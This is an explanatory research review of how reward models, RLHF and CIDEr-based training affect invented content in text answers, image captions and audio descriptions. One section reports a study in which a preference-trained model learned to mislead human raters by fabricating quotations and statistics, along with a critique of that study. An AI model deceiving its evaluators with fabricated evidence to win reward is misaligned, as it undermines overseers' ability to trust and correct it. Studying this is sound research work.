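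Zhou and colleagues also examined the human choices used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so raters were slightly biased against them. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters did not favor it. The gap in the reward scores looks far larger than the gap in the data. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 5.89 points would mean that raters prefer the plain reply more than 99% of the time. The short test replies may exaggerate the gap in scores, because they contained little besides the opening.

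In a separate experiment relevant to the catch rate, the same group showed 25 people the beginnings of an AI system's answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. If caption raters behave similarly, they replay the recording when a caption hedges but not when it makes a plain statement such as "A dog barks in the distance", even if that statement is false. Hedging would then be even less rewarding than in the table.

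Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of confidence more cleanly by keeping each answer the same and changing only an added confidence score, which was either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for answers that raters had originally rejected. Language models also stated high confidence more often after preference training than before it.

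In Leng and colleagues' tests, ordinary reinforcement learning generally made answers more accurate but stated confidence less trustworthy. They corrected much of the bias towards overconfidence by training the reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. For one model on one set of mathematics problems, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points, compared with ordinary training.

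Newer reward models still penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four models near the top of a public ranking and the older model that Zhou and colleagues had used. Each answer appeared either plainly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

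Fein and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activations that separated hedged from plain answers, and removed it. This reduced the bias against hedging in every model and left average accuracy on a general test at 70.1%. After the change, the models still scored plain answers higher on questions they could answer, and scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. The bias is therefore an avoidable result of learning from preferences. But the researchers did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so the study does not show what such a model would write.

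### Tastes that raters do not share

The hypothesis assumes that a reward model inherits its bias from people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that a reward model can also have preferences that people don't share. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores of four reward models.

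The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. This is poor performance, but the pairs were built to expose weaknesses, and ordinary pairs should be easier. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked.

On the same pairs, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 on average with being preferred by the reward model and at −0.12 with being preferred by humans. The training data may partly explain this. In it, answers with jargon had won 54.4% of the time against answers without it, and answers with a list had won 65.5% of the time against answers without one. The reward models seem to have turned these modest imbalances into general rules. Additional training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

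None of the five features is grammatical fluency, and a preference for vague answers could even discourage invention, because "various outdoor sounds are audible" is much harder to get wrong than "a dog barks". A bias can also reverse between generations of reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues' models chose the wordier answer about 60% of the time, while several of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised long answers, sometimes so strongly that a short wrong answer outscored a long correct one.

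Fein and colleagues came closest to testing wording itself. To measure how strongly a text showed one language model's style, they compared how predictable it was to that model and to a panel of others. They then correlated this measure with the reward. The average size of the correlation was about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and style. The same style could correlate positively with reward under one reward model and negatively under another. Wording therefore affects the score, but the measure is designed to leave out whatever makes a text predictable to all the models, which is the part nearest to fluency.

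### What happens to accuracy after training

Some evidence suggests that training on human preferences can make a model more accurate, even if the reward is biased. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source. GPT-3, the model they started from, did so in 41%. Captioning is closer to these tasks than to answering open questions. However, InstructGPT had also learned by imitating the contractors' answers, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from preferences.

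In a more direct comparison, Chaduvula and colleagues took seven open models that had already learned to follow instructions, trained each with standard DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers for factual errors. The share of answers with noticeable errors rose in five models, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B but only from 7.2% to 8.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. It fell in the two models that had made the most errors before the training, from 42.4% to 30.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 43.2% to 40.0% for Llama-3.2-1B.

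Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the increases to training that rewards fluent and confident answers, but this is an interpretation, because their experiment did not vary fluency or confidence. They do show that it matters which answer in a pair is marked as the winner. When they swapped the labels in every pair whose winner was less factual than its loser, and gave extra weight to pairs that differed in factuality, all seven models had lower error rates than with standard DPO.

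Detail is a competing explanation. *FLAME* (2024) reports that the standard reward often favours longer and more detailed answers, which leads models to make more false claims. In the illustration, this would be a large $g$ unrelated to smooth prose. Even rewards designed for accuracy can favour detail. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines one that gives a more detailed answer a higher reward when the share of correct claims is the same. Another method in that study rewards abstaining more than answering wrongly, so a model does better to abstain when it is unsure.

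### Training that makes errors harder to catch

The illustration treated $d$ as fixed, but training could change it. A model that learns which errors raters miss would make more errors of that kind, and the catch rate would fall. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this effect in an experiment with real raters. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference training that uses a reward model.)

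Wen and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 on 250 reading questions, before and after preference training. For each one, the model received a question about a long story and two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them and a bonus for being correct.

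In one version of the training, the reward model had learned from human judgments of similar arguments. After this training, the raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after, so $d$ in the illustration fell from 0.59 to 0.35. With a general reward model trained on people's votes between chatbots, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. In a programming task, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models' answers hardly became more correct in any of these experiments.

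The model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, its invented evidence supported its answers better. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

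Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models never received the story. The reward models scored only the question, the answers and the argument, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. The model in training received a story so shortened that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. The model therefore had little to gain from trying to answer correctly.

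Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model and a newer language model (Llama 3.1), and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training, and they found no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. So missing information explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the other changes must also have helped to eliminate reward hacking.

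The retest covered only one of the three set-ups and did not include human raters. Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information intentionally, because real raters cannot check long texts in the time they have. The human results still show that these models became better at getting errors past these raters, but not that preference training usually has this effect. When the reward model had access to the evidence, correct answers earned more reward than answers that only sounded correct.

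### From text answers to sounds and pictures

The objection matters for captioning because a reward model can receive a picture or recording and still make little use of it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained image reward models on three sets of human or synthetic preferences, then tested them without the pictures. On new pairs from the set used for training, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on average, and the models could usually pick the preferred response from the text alone.

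In one of the sets, the losing answers were correct answers with false details inserted. A reward model trained on that set identified the loser 98.8% of the time without the picture. It had apparently learned what inserted falsehoods look like in writing, which works only as long as new falsehoods look the same. Li and colleagues' models averaged 91.4% accuracy when tested on the same set they were trained on, and 68.1% on a different set. On the different set, accuracy was 39.5 points lower for pairs where clues in the text pointed to the wrong answer than for pairs where they pointed to the right one.

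A reward model that depends on such clues is like the one that had no story. It may score a smooth caption highly because it cannot detect whether there is a dog, even if its raters listened carefully. *FLAME* and the other text studies cannot measure this problem because their reward models did not have to interpret images or sound. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) describes an early image reward model that sometimes failed to detect invented content. Hegde and colleagues' audio reward model had to learn to judge sound from a limited number of human choices.

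The catch rate may also differ, though it isn't necessarily lower. Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes to check a story of about 5,000 tokens, enough time to play the twenty-second rain recording nine times. Replaying helps a rater check for a dog that should be clearly audible, but it helps less with the faint noise, because the rater has no text to consult that would settle what made it.

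A hedge in a caption can also give the reader information. "There is an unclear noise in the background" describes a real sound in the recording, whereas "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra" only adds doubt to an answer, and a reader who wanted the capital of Australia may reasonably prefer it without the doubt. Raters might therefore value the caption's hedge more than the hedges in the text experiments, although those experiments can't confirm this.

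Most importantly, a captioner can leave the dog out, whereas the reading task forced the model to choose an answer and the hedging tests compared different ways of stating the same answer. In those settings, a reward that penalizes doubt makes answers more confident but doesn't necessarily make more of them false. In captioning, the same reward could lead a model to replace "perhaps a dog barking" with "a dog barks", or to mention only the rain and the car. Leaving the dog out would reduce the number of invented events, but the caption would miss a real sound whenever a dog was barking.

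## Image captioning: rewarding similarity to human captions

Image captioning provides the oldest direct test of whether optimising for a favoured kind of text makes a captioner invent more objects. In 2018 researchers compared captions from the same models before and after reinforcement learning, counting the objects mentioned that were not in the picture. Other groups made similar comparisons in 2021 and 2022. The models are now obsolete, and the reward was an automatic score called CIDEr, not a human judgment. CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles the captions people wrote for the same picture.

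### How CIDEr scores a caption

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, set out to measure how well a caption matches the way most people describe a picture. Their method breaks each sentence into n-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words. An n-gram gets a high weight if it makes up much of the sentence and a low weight if it occurs in the captions of many different pictures, so "a" counts for almost nothing and "frisbee" for a good deal. The weights of all n-grams of length $n$ form a vector $g^n$, and the score for that length is

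$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

where $c$ is the caption and $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ are the reference captions. Each fraction is 0 if the two sentences share no n-grams and 1 if they contain the same ones in the same proportions. The final score is the average over the four lengths.

Researchers mostly train with CIDEr-D, a variant that Vedantam and colleagues made harder to exploit. It lowers the score of a caption that is much longer or shorter than the references, and it gives no extra credit for repeating a phrase. It also multiplies the result by 10, and papers usually multiply that by another 100, so a printed score of 100 means an average similarity of about 0.1.

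The calculation doesn't use the picture, so a word that matches no reference lowers the score by the same amount whether the object is absent or the annotators didn't mention it.

An example with made-up numbers shows how such a score can encourage guessing. Suppose one reference caption has eight words, all words have equal weight, and only single words count. A four-word caption with two matching words has a similarity of $2/\sqrt{4 \times 8}$, or 0.35. If the model adds "bench", the similarity rises to 0.47 if the reference also contains that word and falls to 0.32 if it does not. The possible gain is about three times the possible loss, so adding the word raises the score on average if its chance of matching is above 24%. Guesses just above that threshold would be wrong about three times in four. If all four original words already matched, the threshold would be 47%, so guessing helps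 less when a model's captions are better.

Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a model's caption, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", in which the bench was invented. The caption had a CIDEr score of 0.87 (usually printed as 87). Another model's caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", contained no invented object and scored 0.54.

### Self-critical training

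Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, identified two weaknesses in training captioners to imitate human captions. In training, a captioner continues from the words of a human caption, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Imitation also doesn't directly improve the scores, such as CIDEr, that researchers used to judge captioners.

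Their method has the captioner write two captions for each training picture. For the sampled caption $w^s$, it picks each word at random according to its probabilities. For the greedy caption $\hat{w}$, it always takes the most probable next word, as it would in ordinary use. Training then follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s)$$

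where $r$ is the CIDEr score and $\theta$ stands for the captioner's parameters. If the sampled caption scores higher than the greedy one, it becomes more probable, and if it scores lower, it becomes less probable. The method is "self-critical" because the model's own usual output sets the standard.

The logarithm is a sum over the words of the caption, so every word gets the same multiplier. Let $s_t$ be the raw scores that the network gives to all possible words at position $t$ before converting them into probabilities. The gradient for these is

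$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t} = \big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\big(p_\theta(w_t) - 1_{w_t^s}\big)$$

where $1_{w_t^s}$ is 1 for the word in the sample and 0 for every other word. Suppose a model's greedy caption were the one about the phone and its sample were the one with the bench. The multiplier would be 0.87 − 0.54 = 0.33. If the model had given "bench" a probability of 0.2, training would push up the raw score of that word in proportion to 0.33 × 0.8, or 0.26, even if the rest of the caption had earned all of the extra credit. Other samples, in which an invented bench lowers the score, should correct this over time, but only if the score drops by enough.

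Self-critical training raised the best CIDEr score on the public leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7. It also made the models assign higher probabilities to the words they chose. Rennie and colleagues give the example of a boat pictured in an unusual place. Before the training, their best group of models described it as "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it", with an average probability of about 29% per word. Afterwards the caption was more grammatical and more accurate, "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building", and the average was about 82%. A weaker group of models went from "a couple of bikes parked next to each other" to "a statue of a man on a bike with a building". Both captions were wrong, but the average rose from 37% to 69%.

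The method became a standard second stage of training for image captioners. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) still took it as the method to improve on.

### Counting absent objects with CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues needed a measure that took account of what was in the picture, and introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

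$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of absent objects mentioned}}{\text{number of objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of captions with an absent object}}{\text{number of captions}}$$

The caption with the bench mentions three objects: a person, a phone and a bench. One of the three is not in the image, so the caption's $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3. The other caption mentions two objects, both in the image, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0. For the two captions together, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/5 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/2.

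The calculation uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled 80 types of object and written at least five captions per picture. A program finds the object words in a caption and uses a list of synonyms to assign them to the 80 types. An object counts as present if it appears in either the labels or the reference captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of these sources overstated the invention rate. People leave out objects when they write captions, and the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables".

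CHAIR misses anything outside its list of 80 object types. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *MOCHa*, give the example of a picture of a child playing the drums with the caption "A man playing the guitar". CHAIR finds no error, because guitars are not on the list and "man" and "child" both count as "person". It also ignores wrong colours, numbers and actions, and it does not measure coverage.

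Caption length also affects the results, according to *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024). The 2018 captions averaged nine words. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies the same measure to descriptions of up to 512 tokens, so percentages from the two periods are not comparable.

### Invention before and after CIDEr training

Rohrbach and colleagues tested five captioners before and after self-critical training, using the standard COCO test set of 5,000 pictures. LRCN and FC receive a single summary of the picture. The other three use attention to focus on different parts of the picture as they write. The table gives CIDEr scores and the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the picture.

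| Model | CIDEr after imitation | CIDEr after CIDEr training | Captions with an absent object, after imitation | Captions with an absent object, after CIDEr training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

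The invention rate rose in three models, stayed the same in one and fell in one. TopDown mentioned an absent object in about 260 more captions, which is a large increase. FC did so in about 50 fewer, which could be chance, since each row describes a single trained model. But FC gained more than eight points of CIDEr without inventing more, so a higher score does not require more invention. Longer captions do not obviously explain the differences between models, because Rohrbach and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's average caption length and its invention rate.

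They suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise absent objects enough. They measured how strongly a caption's CIDEr score correlated with its mentioning no absent objects. The correlation was 0.258 for FC, 0.228 for Att2In and 0.185 for TopDown, while these models' invention rates changed by −1.0, +1.4 and +5.2 points respectively. The invention rate therefore rose most in the model with the weakest correlation. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results fit the suggestion.

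The bench calculation also allows for a fall in invented objects. CIDEr training pushes a model towards a particular level of willingness to guess, so a model that guessed more freely than that after imitation training would become more cautious. This may be what happened to FC, although nobody tested it.

How often a model invents objects also depends on how it chooses its final caption. All the results in the table use beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial captions at each step. In every model trained by imitation, this gave fewer absent objects than a narrower search. But after CIDEr training, Att2In invented objects in 12.2% of captions with beam search and only 10.8% with greedy choice, which keeps one partial caption at each step. Its rate with greedy choice before CIDEr training must have been above 10.8%, so the training raised this model's rate with beam search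 but lowered it with greedy choice.

Beam search cannot explain all of the increases. In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) trained two captioners without beam search. CIDEr training raised the invention rate from 10.1% to 11.9% in UpDown, which has the same design as TopDown-BB, and from 9.1% to 9.6% in AoA, a newer model. They then gave both models the names of the objects that a separate detector had found in the picture. With those names, CIDEr training lowered the rate in UpDown from 6.4% to 5.9%, but still raised it in AoA from 7.1% to 7.8%.

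The object names cut UpDown's rate after imitation training from 10.1% to 6.4%, a drop about twice as large as the increase from CIDEr training. Much of what these models invented therefore came from poor information about the picture.

### Training captions to pass as human

Another experiment used a different method to reward captions for resembling human ones and had the opposite result. In *Speaking the Same Language*, Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017) wanted to stop captioning models from repeating stock phrases. Their baseline model described four different skiing pictures with the same sentence, "a man riding skis down a snow covered slope".

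They used adversarial training, in which two networks compete. The captioner writes captions, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell them from human ones. The discriminator receives a set of captions $S$ together with the picture $x$ and outputs $D(S,x)$, its estimate of the probability that people wrote these captions for this picture. Its training lowers

$$-\log D(S_{\text{human}}, x) - \log\big(1 - D(S_{\text{machine}}, x)\big) - \log\big(1 - D(S_{\text{other}}, x)\big)$$

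where $S_{\text{other}}$ contains human captions of a different picture. Because of this last term, the discriminator has to reject well-written captions that don't fit the picture. The captioner learns by trying to make the discriminator accept its captions as human.

Rohrbach and colleagues applied CHAIR to the captions of this adversarial model and its baseline. The share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image was 10.7% for the baseline and 8.2% for the adversarial model, and the share of absent objects among all objects mentioned fell from 7.7% to 6.5%. CIDEr also fell, from 100.4 to 79.3, but people did not judge the adversarial model's captions to be worse. Shetty and colleagues showed judges captions from both models for 482 pictures and asked which was the better description in terms of correctness and relevance. At least three of the five judges preferred the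 adversarial caption in 36.9% of cases and the baseline caption in 34.8%.

Shetty and colleagues attribute the low automatic scores to word choice. The adversarial captions used about twice as many different words (2,176 against 1,085) and more unusual phrases, which are less likely to match a reference. Rohrbach and colleagues explain the drop in invented objects by noting that people seldom mention objects that are not there. Such a mention is therefore a strong clue that a caption is not human, so the captioner learns to avoid it.

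This result deserves as much weight as the increase in TopDown. Invention fell under the adversarial reward, which favours text that reads as if a person wrote it and so is closer than CIDEr to the everyday meaning of "natural-sounding". But the discriminator also received the picture and had been trained to spot captions that didn't match it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rewarding human-sounding text from the effect of checking it against the picture. A score for how well the objects in the captions matched those in the references also fell, from 0.345 to 0.318, so the adversarial captions may have mentioned fewer of the real objects or used rarer words for them.

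### Where the invented objects came from

Rohrbach and colleagues also tested two rival explanations for captioning errors, misperception and the language prior. They trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. An error that the picture-only model would also make probably comes from misperceiving the picture, while one that the word-only model would make probably comes from habits of language. For example, one caption was "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The picture-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word-only model's top prediction for the last word was "fork".

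They then removed parts of TopDown step by step, which increased the share of captions with absent objects from 10.8% to as much as 25.7%. The versions that invented fewer objects tended to make errors like those of the picture-only model, and those that invented more tended to make errors like those of the word-only model. Early in FC's training, its errors resembled those of the word-only model, and later those of the picture-only model. Rohrbach and colleagues conclude from this that captioners learn fluent language before they learn to use the picture.

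This supports the view that the language prior can cause models to invent objects even without a reward for fluency. However, the analysis compares different model designs, so it does not show whether the language prior caused the additional objects that TopDown invented after CIDEr training.

Other findings support the same conclusion. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of the invented objects, depending on the model, and dining tables were the most common in almost every model. Invented tables often followed words such as "sitting" or "on top of", sinks followed "kitchen", and beds followed "laying". Models also invented more objects when the test pictures contained pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. For TopDown after imitation, the rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

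Invented objects tended to come late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption. Rohrbach and colleagues took this as a sign that earlier words had prompted the invented objects. That explanation is plausible, but word position alone is weak evidence for it, because real objects often come late too, as in "a man sitting at a table".

A more direct test prevented TopDown from naming any absent object and compared the resulting captions with its usual ones. In 47.3% of cases where the usual caption had an invented object, the words after that object also differed. One invention could lead to another. For example, TopDown invented a chair after inventing a cat, and a frisbee after inventing a dog.

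The restricted captions also show that CIDEr can score a caption with an error higher than one without it. One picture showed an animal lying on the ground with a frisbee. TopDown wrongly called the animal a cat but mentioned the frisbee, and scored 37.0. The restricted version, "A black and white animal laying on the ground", avoided the error but left out the frisbee, and scored 17.4.

### How people rated the captions

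If people's ratings penalize mentions of absent objects as little as CIDEr does, a reward based on those ratings would have the same weakness. Rohrbach and colleagues collected captions from five models for 500 pictures. Three crowdworkers looked at each picture and rated every caption from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). For each picture, the researchers calculated the correlation between the average ratings and the automatic scores, then averaged the correlations over all 500 pictures.

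CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.282 with the ratings. Adding a term that rewards captions for mentioning no absent objects ($1 - \text{CHAIR}_s$) raised the correlation to 0.321. The same term raised the correlations of two other standard scores by about 0.03 each. Raters therefore penalised absent objects more than these scores did, at least when they could see the picture. This counts against the claim that raters readily forgive inventions in image captions, although the improvement is small and even the combined score explains little of the variation in ratings. Raters did not score fluency separately, so the study cannot show whether smooth wording made them more lenient.

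### Larger models and unfamiliar pictures

By 2022, researchers trained captioners on millions of pictures with text from the web before training them on COCO. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) checked whether CIDEr training still made such models invent objects more often. They used COCO for familiar pictures and the NoCaps dataset for pictures of object types that the COCO captions do not cover. For NoCaps, they extended the list of object types to 139.

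| Model | Test pictures | Captions with an absent object, without CIDEr training | Captions with an absent object, with CIDEr training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR Base | familiar | 13.0% | 13.5% |
| VinVL Base | familiar | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| VinVL Large | familiar | 10.5% | 10.6% |
| OFA Large | familiar | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| VinVL Base | unfamiliar | 21.2% | 32.1% |
| OFA Large | unfamiliar | 10.2% | 12.4% |

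On familiar pictures, the changes are below one percentage point and vary in direction. Dai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CIDEr training harms faithfulness. Their evidence is much stronger for unfamiliar pictures, where the rate for VinVL Base rose by half. The share of absent objects among all objects it mentioned also rose, from 12.1% to 17.4%, so the increase did not come only from naming more objects. Its CIDEr score on these pictures still improved, from 83.1 to 87.5. The same training made OFA more faithful on familiar pictures but less faithful on unfamiliar ones.

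In one example, the human caption reads "A dresser with all of the drawers closed and something on top." Without CIDEr training, OFA wrote "A dresser with a bunch of drawers on it". With CIDEr training, it wrote "A chest of drawers with a mirror on top of it", though there was no mirror. The annotator called the unclear object "something", much as caption A treats the faint noise behind the rain, while the trained model named a likely object. In another example, VinVL described a face painted on a rubbish bin as a picture of a dog.

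Dai and colleagues speculate that CIDEr training encourages models to take more risks with details that probably resemble the reference captions. On this explanation, a model has learned which guesses tend to be right on COCO pictures, but the same guesses fail more often with unfamiliar objects, and the model gets no reward on the new pictures that would correct them. The explanation is reasonable, but only two models were tested on unfamiliar pictures both with and without CIDEr training.

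Another of their experiments shows that CIDEr can change little even when a captioner invents far fewer objects. They gave a captioner extra imitation training on short descriptions of single parts of a picture, such as "The water is calm." On unfamiliar pictures, the share of captions with absent objects fell from 33.5% to 13.9%, while CIDEr rose only from 59.8 to 62.8. The captions became slightly more cautious, with 0.24 fewer objects each on average. For a picture of a printer, the model described a pair of scissors on a piece of paper before the extra training and "A large black machine" after it.

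### CIDEr as a substitute for fluency or human preference

These experiments don't directly support the fluency hypothesis, because CIDEr only partly measures fluency. Vedantam and colleagues included runs of up to four words partly to capture grammar, so a caption with jumbled words scores badly. But so does a fluent caption in unusual words, as the adversarial captions did. CIDEr training could raise the score through better grammar, more stock phrases or more guesses at likely objects, and none of these studies measured how much each contributed.

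CIDEr also does not measure what people prefer. Vedantam and colleagues wrote, "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." To validate the score, they asked people which of two sentences was more similar to a third, without showing them the picture. With 48 reference captions per picture, CIDEr scores matched the majority judgment in 84% of cases. This is good evidence that CIDEr measures similarity between sentences, but the participants did not say which description they liked or whether it was true.

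The results show that training on a reward that cannot distinguish an absent object from an unmentioned one can make a captioner invent more objects, particularly for unfamiliar pictures. They do not show that a preference for fluent text has this effect. Ben-Kish and colleagues claim more broadly that reinforcement learning on standard scores or human preferences often increases hallucination, but the CIDEr experiments bear only on standard scores. To test fluency, researchers would have to reward better wording among captions that name the same objects, then see whether the captioner began to add others.

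### Rewarding correct and complete object lists

Reinforcement learning can also reduce invention if the reward takes absent objects into account. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, considered using $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$ as the reward, but a model could earn a high score from that by naming very few objects. They combined it with coverage instead:

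$$\text{OCS} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$ and $R$ is coverage, counted in objects. A caption scores well only if both are high. This reward doesn't measure wording, so on its own it could lead a model to produce bare lists of objects. To discourage this, Nguyen and colleagues also penalised drift from the original model's word probabilities.

The method reduced the share of InstructBLIP's detailed descriptions of COCO pictures that mentioned an object not in the picture from 59.1% to 17.8%. Coverage hardly changed for this older open model (71.3% before and 70.2% after), and a standard measure of similarity in meaning to the human captions rose slightly, from 85.8 to 86.9. In a second model, LLaVA, the share of descriptions with an absent object fell from 62.7% to 22.2%.

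Some of this improvement is expected, because the reward and the test use the same list of 80 object types. A model could learn to be careful about those and still invent others. On a dataset with more objects per picture and a broader way of identifying them, the share fell less, from 72.0% to 43.0%. Each result also comes from a single training run. The change is still much larger than any that CIDEr training produced, and it did not require clumsy prose. For one picture of a skier, the original model added a snowboarder, a group of cheering spectators and a chairlift. The retrained model described the skier as "alone on the slope, with no other people visible".

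## How invented sounds are measured and where they come from

Audio researchers use three kinds of test to find invented sounds. For the rain recording, which contains no dog, the tests would look like this:

- A yes-or-no question: "Is there a sound of a dog?" The correct answer is no.
- A question that presupposes the sound: "How far away is the barking dog?" A correct answer points out that there is no dog.
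- A free description: "Describe this audio." A person or a program then compares each sound in the answer with a list of the sounds in the recording.

The fluency hypothesis is about descriptions, where the model mentions the dog without being asked about it. In the other two tests, the researcher has already mentioned the dog, so a wrong answer may come from a tendency to agree. Much of the evidence still comes from questions because short answers are easier to score than descriptions.

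### Yes-or-no questions

In *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024) ran an early test of this kind on models that are now obsolete. They asked 15,110 questions about sounds that were present in AudioCaps recordings and the same number about absent sounds. They chose the absent sounds in three ways: at random, from the most common sounds in the dataset, or from the sounds that most often accompany those in the clip.

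The models answered yes far too often. SALMONN-13B answered yes for about 99% of the sounds that were present, but also for 63% of randomly chosen absent sounds and 79% of absent sounds that often accompany the present ones. Yet some of these models could describe a recording about as well as a dedicated captioner. About 28% of the objects in Qwen-Audio-Chat's descriptions did not appear in the reference data, compared with 27% for the dedicated captioner, and both mentioned about 15% of the reference objects.

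Kuan and colleagues concluded that the models could hear but had trouble with the questions. One piece of evidence is that telling SALMONN-7B to listen closely and consider the question carefully raised its score for rejecting absent sounds by 30 points out of 100, while the instruction "Listen." raised it by only 5. They also had ChatGPT answer without the audio, using the dedicated captioner's text and a transcript of any speech. It rejected 98% of the randomly chosen absent sounds, but it also denied about 38% of the sounds that were there, presumably because the captions had left them out.

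Later benchmarks added items that people had checked. In *AHa-Bench*, Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on about a thousand items, mostly yes-or-no questions, and sorted the errors into semantic errors, acoustic errors and confusions between the two. *HalluAudio* has 5,720 questions about speech, music and environmental sounds. Its results show why a test needs questions about both present and absent sounds. Kimi-Audio answered 93.6% of the questions about present sounds correctly, but only 6.4% of those about random absent ones. It said yes about 94% of the time whether or not the sound was present, so its answers gave practically no information about the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni did well on both kinds of question (88.0% and 98.2%).

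Audio Flamingo 3 had the opposite bias to Kimi-Audio, with 27.0% correct for present sounds and 83.7% for absent ones. But in *SpotSound* (2026), which used different recordings, the same model scored 85.5% and 95.0%. The recordings, the names of the sounds and the phrasing of the questions could all contribute to this difference, so one yes-or-no benchmark is a poor guide to how well a model detects sounds.

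### Questions that presuppose the sound

In March 2026, Seth and colleagues introduced AHA-Eval, a set of 6,500 test items. They kept only clips whose human captions agreed about the main sounds, then had Gemini 3 Pro propose four absent sounds for each clip. Two suited the scene, such as a cow mooing outdoors, and two did not, such as beeping in a nature recording. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer treated the absent sound as present, and its judgments matched human judgments in 92.4% of a sample of 200.

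The table shows how often models accepted an absent sound when the question was in writing.

| Model | Yes-or-no question, unrelated sound | Yes-or-no question, plausible sound | Presupposing question, unrelated sound | Presupposing question, plausible sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.6% | 28.3% | 68.7% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.6% | 21.4% | 76.3% | 86.0% |
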